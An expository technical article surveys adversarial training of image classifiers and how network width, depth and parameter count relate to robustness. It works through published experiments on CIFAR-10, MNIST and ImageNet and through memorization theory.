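# How Large, Wide and Deep Adversarially Trained Networks Need to Be

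## Adversarial training and the measures of network size

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to classify inputs correctly even after someone has altered them slightly to cause a mistake. The training procedure alters copies of the training images to increase the network's error as much as it can within a fixed limit, then trains the network on those copies. By 2020 the method and its variants had become the usual way to make networks robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had already found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. It is harder to say how much more it needs, and why, partly because "size" and "robust" can each mean several things.

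### One image and a small change

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose an attacker can shift each number in a photograph of a cat by up to 8, so that a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A person would hardly notice the change, but the network may well classify the photograph as a dog.

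The limit on the change is the perturbation radius, ε. Most researchers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so the limit becomes 8/255 (some write 0.031, others just 8). This limit applies to the largest change in any single value, called the ℓ∞ norm. Less often, researchers limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, the ℓ2 norm, usually to 128/255 on CIFAR-10. The two limits are not interchangeable, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times 128/255. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 0.3.

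Standard training uses unmodified images only. It looks for weights θ (the adjustable numbers in the network) that make the average loss small, where the loss ℓ is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training puts a second problem inside that one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big]$$

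Inside the brackets, the weights stay fixed and the attacker searches among all images x′ within ε of the original x for the one with the highest loss. The symbol E denotes the average of that worst loss over images and labels. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower this average. If the result is close to zero, permitted changes can fool the network on only a few images, but it may not get that low. Mądry and colleagues point out that, once the set of permitted changes is fixed, the lowest achievable value depends on the network's architecture, including its size.

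### Attacks for training and attacks for testing

Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so researchers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within ε of the image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each of the 3,072 values would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that is now more than ε from the original back within that limit, and repeats. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2, with an ε of 8. After the last step, the weights get one ordinary update, computed on the altered image instead of the original.

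Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing images with much higher loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks rarely do much better than PGD, though it can't rule out an isolated bad point. An attack that uses only one large step takes less computation, but at large radii, networks trained against it overfit to it and then fail against PGD.

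Clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images that a trained network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The best-known CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD.

Robust accuracy is measured under a stated attack, and an attack that fails on an image does not prove that every attack would fail. The measurement can therefore overestimate true robust accuracy but not underestimate it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified two weaknesses in PGD, its fixed step size and the loss it usually uses. If a network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero,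 which leaves PGD no direction to follow. This happens even though dividing all the scores by 100 would leave every answer unchanged.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores. The third finds the smallest change that flips the answer, and the fourth makes random changes and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

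Weak attacks can distort comparisons of network size. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a very large network with an alternative loss called MART. Its accuracy was 71.08% against 20 steps of PGD but 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks. Comparing this network with a smaller one on PGD alone could therefore have overstated the benefit of size by about ten points.

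The natural ceiling for accuracy on adversarial images is below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) includes a small test in which people correctly classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack, because roughly a tenth of them no longer fitted their original labels.

### Clean loss plus a penalty

Many versions of adversarial training fit one formula, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, write as the clean loss plus λ times the rise in loss under attack:

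$$\ell(\theta; x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big[\ell(\theta; x', y) - \ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Setting λ = 0 gives standard training. At λ = 1, the two clean-loss terms cancel, leaving the min-max objective. Larger values put more weight on stability. Whether one value of λ suits networks of every width is an open question.

TRADES, the best-known variant, changes what the penalty measures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that the error under attack equals the error on clean inputs plus the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary (the surface where its answer changes). TRADES keeps the clean loss for the first part. For the second, it penalizes the difference between the network's predicted probabilities on the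 clean image and on the attacked one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network that predicts the same probabilities for every image has a penalty of zero.

The two terms can therefore conflict. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which points lie on a line and their labels alternate in stripes of width ε. The classifier that gets every point right without an attacker gets every point wrong under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is right half the time in both cases. They found a milder trade-off when they trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10. As they raised the weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

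Zhang and colleagues divide the penalty by λ instead of multiplying by it, so their 1/λ = 6 is λ = 6 in the formula above. Gowal and colleagues call the same weight β. The TRADES baseline in *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses the value 6.

### Counting the size of a wide residual network

Most experiments on robustness and size use one family of networks, which *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced for standard training. These networks are built mainly from 3 × 3 convolutions. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers, each called a channel (a colour photograph has three), slides a small window of weights across them, and produces a new stack. A residual block consists of two such layers and adds their output to its input.

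The blocks are grouped into three stages, the first at the full 32 × 32 resolution, the second at 16 × 16 and the third at 8 × 8. Width is the number of channels per layer. In the thinnest version, the stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels, and the widening factor k multiplies all three numbers. Depth is the number of layers in sequence or, in some papers, the number of blocks.

In the name WRN-d-k, d is the depth in layers and k is the widening factor. The network has three stages of N blocks, and each block has two convolutions, which makes 6N. There is one more convolution before the first stage and one in each stage on the shortcut around its first block, where the number of channels changes, so d = 6N + 4. WRN-28-10 therefore has 4 blocks per stage and WRN-70-16 has 11.

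A 3 × 3 convolution with c input channels and c output channels has 9 × c × c weights, or 230,400 at 160 channels. Doubling the width to 320 channels quadruples the number of weights to 921,600, because the input and output channels both double. Doubling the depth to two layers of 160 channels only doubles the number, to 460,800. Doubling a network's width therefore takes as many weights as quadrupling its depth.

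The same arithmetic explains most of the gap between the two networks. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 multiplies the blocks by 11/4 and the squared width by (16/10)², about 7 times in all. The true ratio is 7.3, since the first convolution in each stage has fewer input channels and does not grow in proportion. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, list the parameters (all the trainable numbers) and the FLOPs (the arithmetic operations for one forward pass) of four common sizes:

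| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels in the three stages | Parameters | FLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 160, 320, 640 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion |
| WRN-34-12 | 5 | 192, 384, 768 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion |
| WRN-46-14 | 7 | 224, 448, 896 | 128 million | 18.6 billion |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 256, 512, 1,024 | 267 million | 38.8 billion |

Parameters and FLOPs rise together in this table only because all the networks have the same proportions. In WRN-28-10, stage three holds about 76% of the parameters and stage one less than 5%. Yet each of the three stages accounts for about a third of the FLOPs, because the network applies each weight in stage one at 1,024 positions and each weight in stage three at only 64. Moving channels from stage three to stage one can therefore reduce the number of parameters while increasing FLOPs.

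FLOPs can also refer to the computation in a whole training run, most of which goes to the attack. Ten-step PGD adds ten forward and backward passes through the network before each update. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than standard training.

### Lipschitz constants and the protected radius

Theorists usually ask how fast a network's scores can change. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

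$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If it covers the whole input space it is the global constant; if it covers only inputs near one point, it is the local constant there.

Suppose a classifier labels each x between 0 and 4 by the sign of f(x) = x² − 1. The slope of f is 2x, which is largest at x = 4, so the global Lipschitz constant is 8. Within 0.5 of x = 2, the slope is at most 5, so the local Lipschitz constant there is 5.

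At x = 2 the function equals 3. This is the margin, the amount by which the score exceeds the point where the label flips. A change of size r can lower the score by at most L × r, so the label cannot flip as long as r is smaller than the margin divided by L. The global constant guarantees a radius of 3/8, or 0.375. The local constant of 5 guarantees a radius of 0.5, because the score can fall by at most 2.5 between x = 1.5 and x = 2.5. It does not guarantee the full quotient, 3/5 = 0.6, because it holds only within that interval. The label actually flips at x = 1, a distance of 1 from the input. Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a guaranteed radius, but this is often much smaller than the real one.

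With ten classes, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If each score has Lipschitz constant L, the difference between two scores can change at a rate of up to 2L, so the protected radius is the margin divided by 2L. A small L alone does not make a network more robust, because dividing all the scores by ten divides both L and the margin by ten and leaves the radius unchanged.

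The same definition shows how changes too small to see can do damage. For ℓ∞ changes, the Lipschitz constant of a linear score is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If each of the 3,072 inputs has a weight of 0.01, the constant is 30.7. Shifting every input value by 8/255 in the worst direction then changes the score by 0.96.

### Three things "needs more capacity" can mean

The claim that robustness needs a larger network can be about representation, meaning that no setting of a small network's weights gives a robust classifier. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that a straight line separates. A square around each point contains the permitted changes to it, and the line cuts through some of these squares. Only a more complicated boundary avoids all the squares, and a small network may be unable to represent one.

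A network may also need to be larger because gradient descent can't find good weights in a smaller one, even though they exist. When Mądry and colleagues trained low-capacity networks against PGD, some ended up assigning every image to the same class, although standard training could make the same networks accurate. They attribute this to the small capacity, and may well be right, but the collapse alone can't show whether robust weights didn't exist or training failed to find them. A proof that such weights exist would rule out the first explanation but wouldn't show that training can find them.

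Or it can be about generalization, meaning robustness on images that the network has never seen. Adding parameters is not the only way to improve this. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone and reached a robust accuracy of 50.80%. With 500,000 additional images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled, the same architecture reached 58.41%. Both networks had 36.5 million parameters, so a limit on what the network could represent does not explain the lower figure. Without the extra images, a network with about five times as many parameters reached 52.91%.

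## The first experiments on capacity

Until 2016, researchers had tested adversarial training as a defence only on small collections of images such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also varied the size of the network, starting from Inception v3, a standard convolutional image classifier of the time.

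### Scaling Inception v3

In each batch of 32 training images, Kurakin and colleagues altered 16 and left the rest clean. Their one-step attack moved every pixel value by ε towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. They avoided using the correct label in the attack because a network trained that way learned to recognize the alteration itself. Its accuracy was 88.7% on altered images (at ε = 8) but only 76.6% on clean ones.

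They varied the size by multiplying the number of channels in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2, so the widest network had about 16 times as many weights as the narrowest. For each factor, they trained one network with adversarial training and one without. Clean accuracy rose with width in both cases, so they measured robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean images. A ratio of 1 means the attack does not lower accuracy.

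With adversarial training, the ratio rose steadily with width and came close to 1 for the one-step attack at twice the normal width. In networks trained without it, the ratio peaked at an intermediate width. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the widest of these networks had begun to overfit.

They also made the network deeper by adding two Inception blocks, the multi-branch units that make up the network. With adversarial training, this raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 73.5% to 75.4% at ε = 2, and from 73.9% to 74.4% at ε = 16. They conclude that deeper networks benefit more from adversarial training, but their results only weakly support this. At ε = 2, the deeper network also did better under attack after standard training (33.5% against 30.8%), so adversarial training added 41.9 points to its accuracy and 42.7 points to the original network's. Adversarial training did lower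 the deeper network's clean accuracy slightly less, by 0.6 points instead of 0.8.

The bigger problem is that the steady improvement with size was mostly against an easy, single-step attack. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times, the adversarially trained Inception v3 classified only 1.5% of images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 0.7% for the network with standard training. Wider networks tended to do better against this iterative attack too, with some exceptions, but none came near a ratio of 1. Training on the iterative attack brought no benefit, and they wondered whether it needed much larger networks.

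### A tenfold wider network on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues could test capacity against a stronger attack because their networks did learn from PGD. On MNIST, they began with a tiny network with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters (output channels) and a layer of 64 units. They doubled all three repeatedly until the network had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units. The loss on PGD images fell as the networks grew. A network of the largest size kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 when they attacked it with 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points.

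On CIFAR-10, they compared a "simple" residual network with a "wide" one that had ten times as many channels in each stage, and so roughly a hundred times as many weights. They trained each network separately on clean images, on images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, which moves every pixel value by the full ε in one step), and on PGD images. The last row of the table gives each network's final loss on the kind of image it was trained on.

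| | Standard training, simple | Standard training, wide | FGSM training, simple | FGSM training, wide | PGD training, simple | PGD training, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.7% | 95.2% | 87.4% | 90.3% | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% | 90.9% | 95.1% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Training loss | 0.00357 | 0.00371 | 0.0115 | 0.00557 | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

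The FGSM columns show the same failure that Kurakin and colleagues had seen on ImageNet. Both networks classified more than 90% of FGSM images correctly but none of the PGD images, even though one network had a hundred times more weights than the other.

Under PGD training, the wide network's loss was about fifty times lower than the simple network's (0.0218 versus 1.11). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 98% and 33% for the correct class, so the wide network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly, while the simple network could not fit them. Yet the wide network's accuracy on attacked test images was only 2.1 points higher, and it still got more than half of them wrong.

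This is strong evidence that fitting attacked images takes more capacity than fitting clean ones, because both networks had fitted the clean images easily. It is much weaker evidence that capacity limited robustness on new images, because the errors that remain once the training loss is nearly zero are a problem of generalization. The extra width improved clean accuracy more than robustness. Clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points under PGD training, compared with 2.5 points under standard training.

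The 2.1-point gain is probably not due to the choice of test images, since the standard error of the difference is around 0.7 points with 10,000 images. But Mądry and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also wrote in an earlier version of the paper that withstanding strong attacks requires "a significantly larger capacity", then made the claim slightly more cautious by removing "significantly".

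### Boundaries around boxes

A line can separate points but cut through the squares around them, as Mądry and colleagues illustrate. Suppose two points of class A lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and one point of class B lies at (2, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes, so a linear classifier with no hidden units is enough.

If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.8, each point becomes a square with sides of length 1.6. The A squares reach up to a height of 0.8, and the B square reaches down to 0.2. No straight line can separate the B square from both A squares, because the B square overlaps the strip between them. But the three squares don't overlap one another, so a robust classifier exists, such as one that assigns a point to class B if its horizontal coordinate is between 1 and 3.

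That rule needs the absolute value |x − 2|, which a network can compute as the sum of two hidden units, max(0, x − 2) and max(0, 2 − x). Robustness therefore raises the number of hidden units needed in this example from zero to two. With any radius below 0.5, the original straight line is already robust, so no hidden units are needed.

The picture proves that some datasets need a more complex classifier once an attacker can move the points. It doesn't show whether this is true of photographs, or how fast the required complexity grows. Later theorems address the growth rate for particular kinds of data.

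### Why small networks collapse

Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks collapsed and gave every image the same class. The loss function helps explain why. A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, on every image, and an attacker cannot raise that loss by changing the image.

Another network might get almost every clean image right, but on half of them an attack can push the probability of the correct digit down to 0.001. The loss on those images is then about 6.9. Even if the loss on the other half is close to zero, the average adversarial loss is about 3.45, which is higher than the constant network's 2.30, although the constant network has a robust accuracy of only 10%, compared with 50%. For a small network, collapse could therefore be the lowest-loss solution available, and not just a failure of gradient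 descent to find a better one.

Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, kept the networks small and changed the objective. Their procedure leaves an image unaltered if the network already misclassifies it. Otherwise it runs PGD, but if a step pushes the probability of the correct class below a threshold c, it undoes that step and stops. With c = 0.7, an image whose correct class initially has a probability above 0.7 can contribute at most ln(1/0.7), about 0.36, to the loss. An accurate but fragile network therefore has a much lower loss than one that gives the same output for every image, so collapsing to a constant output no longer reduces the loss.

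Their smallest MNIST network had 1 and 2 filters in its two convolutional layers and 32 units in the next layer, and these numbers doubled with each larger network. Standard training gave the two smallest networks about 95% and 97% accuracy, and all the others more than 99%. Under ordinary PGD training, the three smallest collapsed. Kim and Wang then trained every size with ten values of c, from 0 to 0.9, and only the smallest network at c = 0 collapsed.

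The results at c = 0 are particularly informative because that setting puts no cap on the loss, so the procedure differs from ordinary PGD training only in leaving misclassified images unaltered. This was apparently enough to prevent collapse in two of the three networks where it had occurred. The starting points may also have differed, because Kim and Wang first trained their networks on clean images and don't make it clear whether they did the same for the networks that collapsed.

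So a small network can train on attacked images without collapsing. But this doesn't prove that the small networks had robust weights that PGD training failed to find, because the changed objective also allows a network to avoid collapse by being less robust on the difficult images. Measuring the ordinary PGD loss of the networks that didn't collapse would help distinguish these explanations. A loss below 2.30 would show that better weights existed and training didn't find them, while a loss above 2.30 would be no evidence against the view that the constant answer was the best available. Kim and Wang plot accuracies rather than this loss.

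Their synthetic example shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. One class forms two clusters, centred at (1, 7) and (1, −7), and the other forms a single cluster at (−1, 0). A vertical line separates the classes almost perfectly, but an attacker who can move points by a distance of 1.6 can push nearly all of them across it. A curved boundary would be robust, but a straight line can be robust only by misclassifying one of the clusters, so the linear classifier is limited in what it can represent.

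When Kim and Wang trained a linear classifier on attacked points, however, its boundary kept switching between two positions instead of settling on the best compromise. With their changed objective (and c = 0.9), it settled close to the vertical line, which is accurate on clean points but not robust. The new objective stabilized training, but the classifier was still limited in what it could represent, which had caused the instability.

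The same compromise appears in a large network. On CIFAR-10, Kim and Wang trained a WRN-34-10 with c = 0.5 and reached 90.96% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 84.92% and 55.40% for their TRADES network. Softening the attack during training can prevent collapse, but it can't replace capacity without some loss of robustness.

### Capacity without adversarial training

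In the CIFAR-10 table above, the wide network also resists attacks slightly better after standard training: its accuracy under PGD is 3.5%, compared with 0.8% for the narrower network. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) argue that such gains are not real robustness. They trained networks of increasing width on clean images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then took the images that each network classified correctly and measured how many it still got right under attack.

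The wider networks did better against FGSM and PGD but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss and searches for a small change that flips the answer. Sun and colleagues also found that the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shrank as width increased. This would explain the difference, since FGSM and PGD follow that gradient and can fail when it becomes tiny. Croce and Hein later addressed this weakness in AutoAttack.

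The argument is convincing as a warning about weak attacks, but "no real robustness" is a little too strong. Sun and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack in the ℓ2 norm and do not state a radius. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change will nearly always succeed if large changes are allowed. A better comparison would report how much the attack had to change the images at each network width.

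They also used standard training throughout, so their result is not evidence about larger networks with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues did test their wide, PGD-trained network against PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Its accuracy was 46.8%, slightly higher than the 45.8% under ordinary PGD, so vanishing gradients of the usual loss don't seem to explain its robustness.

### Going deeper on ImageNet

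Kurakin and colleagues had suspected that resisting iterative attacks on ImageNet would take much larger networks. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that part of the difficulty came from including clean images in training. They trained ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers, against 30 steps of PGD at ε = 16. Its accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD was 20.9% when they trained it on a mixture of clean and attacked images, as Kurakin and colleagues had done, and 39.2% when they used only attacked images.

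Xie and Yuille trace this to batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different means and variances, so statistics computed over a mixed batch suit neither well. Keeping both kinds of image but normalizing them separately gave 38.3%, almost as good as removing the clean images. Kurakin and colleagues also used batch normalization with mixed batches, so their failure with iterative attacks is not good evidence that their network was too small.

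With normalization under control, Xie and Yuille made the network deeper and trained it only on attacked images:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

(In their main text, they give ResNet-638 a clean accuracy of 68.7%, which doesn't match their own table.)

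Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy under standard training. Xie and Yuille conclude that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose by roughly two points with each doubling of depth, both from 152 to 338 layers and from 338 to 638.

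The gains of 2.4 and 0.5 points differ partly because adversarial training left more error to remove. Under adversarial training, ResNet-152 had an error of 57.8% under attack, and the deeper network removed about 4% of it. Under standard training, the error was only 21.1%, and the deeper network removed about 2% of it. As a share of the existing error, the improvement from depth was therefore about twice as large under adversarial training, rather than five times as large.

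These gains do not seem to depend on the attack being weak. From ResNet-152 to ResNet-638, accuracy rose by 4.8 points under 10 steps of PGD and by 4.5 points under 2,000. But the attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class for each image, and may have missed an easier one among the other 998. The absolute figures therefore probably overstate accuracy against an attacker who would accept any mistake.

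Xie and Yuille gained 3.0 points on ResNet-152 just by holding the normalization statistics constant for the last ten epochs (passes through the training images), which is more than they gained from 186 extra layers. Comparisons of network size can easily go wrong if such details differ between the networks. Xie and Yuille kept them the same, which makes theirs the cleanest of the three early experiments on size. Their explanation is weaker, because they infer from test accuracy that the shallower networks underfit the attacked images, while Mądry and colleagues had shown underfitting directly with the training loss.

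### Larger networks with guaranteed robustness

All these experiments measured robustness with attacks, which can miss a damaging change. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) instead computed a guaranteed upper limit on the loss that any permitted change to an image could cause, and trained networks to lower that limit. Their method gives a verified error, which is an upper limit on the percentage of test images that the network could misclassify under attack.

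The small network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a layer of 100 units. The large network had four convolutional layers, with 32, 32, 64 and 64 filters, and two layers of 512 units. It was both wider and deeper, with about 12 times as many parameters (1.97 million versus 166,000 on MNIST).

| Images and radius | Verified error, small | Verified error, large | Clean error, small | Clean error, large |
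|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 4.99% | 3.67% | 1.37% | 1.08% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 43.10% | 45.66% | 14.87% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 52.75% | 46.59% | 38.91% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 79.25% | 83.43% | 72.24% | 80.56% |

The large network had the lower verified error on both collections at the smaller radius but the higher verified error at the larger radius, even though a larger radius should require more capacity. This may be partly because verified error depends on how tight the computed limit is as well as on the network. If the limit is looser for the large network, its verified error can rise without the network being any easier to fool.

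Wong and colleagues point to another reason. In a network with one hidden layer, their training loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, with a strength proportional to ε. Such a penalty pushes many filters to exactly zero, so a large network may use only part of its capacity.

To remedy this, they trained a sequence of networks instead of enlarging one. Each new network handles only the images for which the earlier ones could not guarantee robustness. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a sequence of small networks lowered the verified error to 39.35%, from 46.59% for the single large network. But its clean error was also 39.35%, higher than the large network's 31.28%.

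## Network size needed to fit separated training data robustly

Mądry and colleagues drew squares around data points to illustrate robustness, but the drawing doesn't show how many extra parameters a network needs to be robust. Theorists have since worked this out, at least roughly, for a finite training set. Suppose there are N training points, each a list of d numbers with a label. For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000 and d is 3,072. A network memorizes the points if it gives each one the right label, and robustly memorizes them if it also gives that label to every input within ε of the point.

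The difficulty depends on how close together points with different labels are. The separation, δ, is the smallest distance between two such points. If ε is more than δ/2, the regions around the closest pair overlap, and some inputs would need two labels at once. So theorists compare ε with δ/2, using the robustness ratio

$$\rho = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

The ratio ρ is 0 without an attacker and reaches 1 when the closest regions touch. Multiplying every pixel value by ten would multiply both ε and δ by ten, but a network could compensate by dividing its first-layer weights by ten. The required size therefore depends on ρ and not on ε or δ alone.

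### How far apart real images are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation of four image datasets in the ℓ∞ norm. One of them, Restricted ImageNet, contains only some of the ImageNet classes. For each training image and each test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The values of ρ in the last column follow from the distances between training images.

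| Collection | ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.30 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.67 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

CIFAR-10's distance of 0.212 is 54 steps on the 0–255 scale. An attacker who moves the two closest images 8 steps each towards each other covers 16 of those steps, so ρ is 16/54, or about 0.30.

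These ratios depend heavily on the radius. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 for MNIST, but at the more usual 0.3 the ratio is 0.81. They also had to remove three of SVHN's 73,257 training images to get the separation in the table. One image appeared twice with different labels, which would make δ zero, and another was mostly noise.

The ℓ∞ distance between two images is large if even one of their 3,072 values differs a lot, so a large δ doesn't mean the images look different. On the other hand, the distance between the closest pair in the whole collection determines δ, and most images are farther than that from their nearest neighbor.

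*OCCAM* (2024) reports that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are also separated, under several norms. But *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found that 5 of 13 datasets contained examples with almost the same features but different labels. In the worst dataset, 32% of the examples had to be removed to leave the rest separated.

If ρ is below 1, a robust classifier always exists. Yang and colleagues prove this with a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest class. An attacked image is at most ε from its own class and at least δ − ε from any other, so its own class is still the nearest. They conclude that these image collections don't require a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues' toy example did require one, but its stripes touched, so δ was zero. However, the nearest-class rule compares an input with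 every member of every class, and the proof doesn't bound the size of a network that could do the same.

### Memorization without an attacker

*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi et al., 2021) proved that about √N parameters, apart from logarithmic factors, are enough to memorize N training examples when the fit need not be robust. (A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.) For CIFAR-10, √N is only about 224, so the 3,072 weights that connect a single unit to the image would outnumber all the other parameters.

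No construction can use much fewer parameters. The VC dimension of a family of networks is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with P parameters, it is at most about P², so fitting arbitrary labels on N points takes at least about √N parameters.

*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) extends this construction. The first layer maps every training point to a position on a line, with the positions at least 2 apart. The network divides the line into blocks and, for each block, stores the positions in one very long binary number and the labels in another. Given an input, the network finds its block, reads the two numbers a few digits at a time, and outputs the label stored with the matching position. The network needs few weights because each weight holds many digits, and Vardi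 and colleagues proved that networks this small need such precise weights.

Yang and Yang show how to trade width for depth. A network with W units per layer and L layers can memorize N points when W²L² is about N, again ignoring logarithmic factors and provided that the points aren't extremely close together. Since W × L stays at about √N, halving the width means doubling the depth. The network has about W² × L weights, so the narrow, deep version needs the fewest. If the separation between points shrinks exponentially as N grows, however, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to N, even without an attacker.

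For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, scaled so that every point lies within distance 1 of the origin, the construction allows positions on the line to exceed a trillion. A change far too small to see could therefore move an image to a position with another label.

### Storing a box around every image

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that about N × d parameters are enough to robustly memorize two classes, in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm, if ρ is below 1/2. (The paper writes δ for the radius and 2ε for the separation, so its condition δ < ε/2 means ρ < 1/2.) For CIFAR-10, N × d is 154 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

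Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, extended this to any number of classes and every ρ below 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. They call the radius μ and the separation λ. Their network is simple enough to write down. For each training image xᵢ with label yᵢ (a whole number from 1 upwards), it computes

$$E_i(x) = y_i - \frac{y_i}{\delta - 2\varepsilon}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\big(0,\ |x_j - x_{i,j}| - \varepsilon\big)$$

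The sum measures how far x lies outside the box of permitted changes around xᵢ. Inside this box the sum is zero, so Eᵢ equals the label. Inside the box of an image with a different label, at least one value of x is δ − 2ε or more outside the box around xᵢ, so Eᵢ is zero or negative. The network outputs the largest of the Eᵢ, or zero if they are all negative, which is the correct label everywhere inside the boxes.

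The network handles the training images one at a time, using two layers for each, and passes the input along from layer to layer. For CIFAR-10 it would have 100,001 layers with up to 9,217 units each. It needs about 12 non-zero weights for every pixel value of every training image, or 1.84 billion in total.

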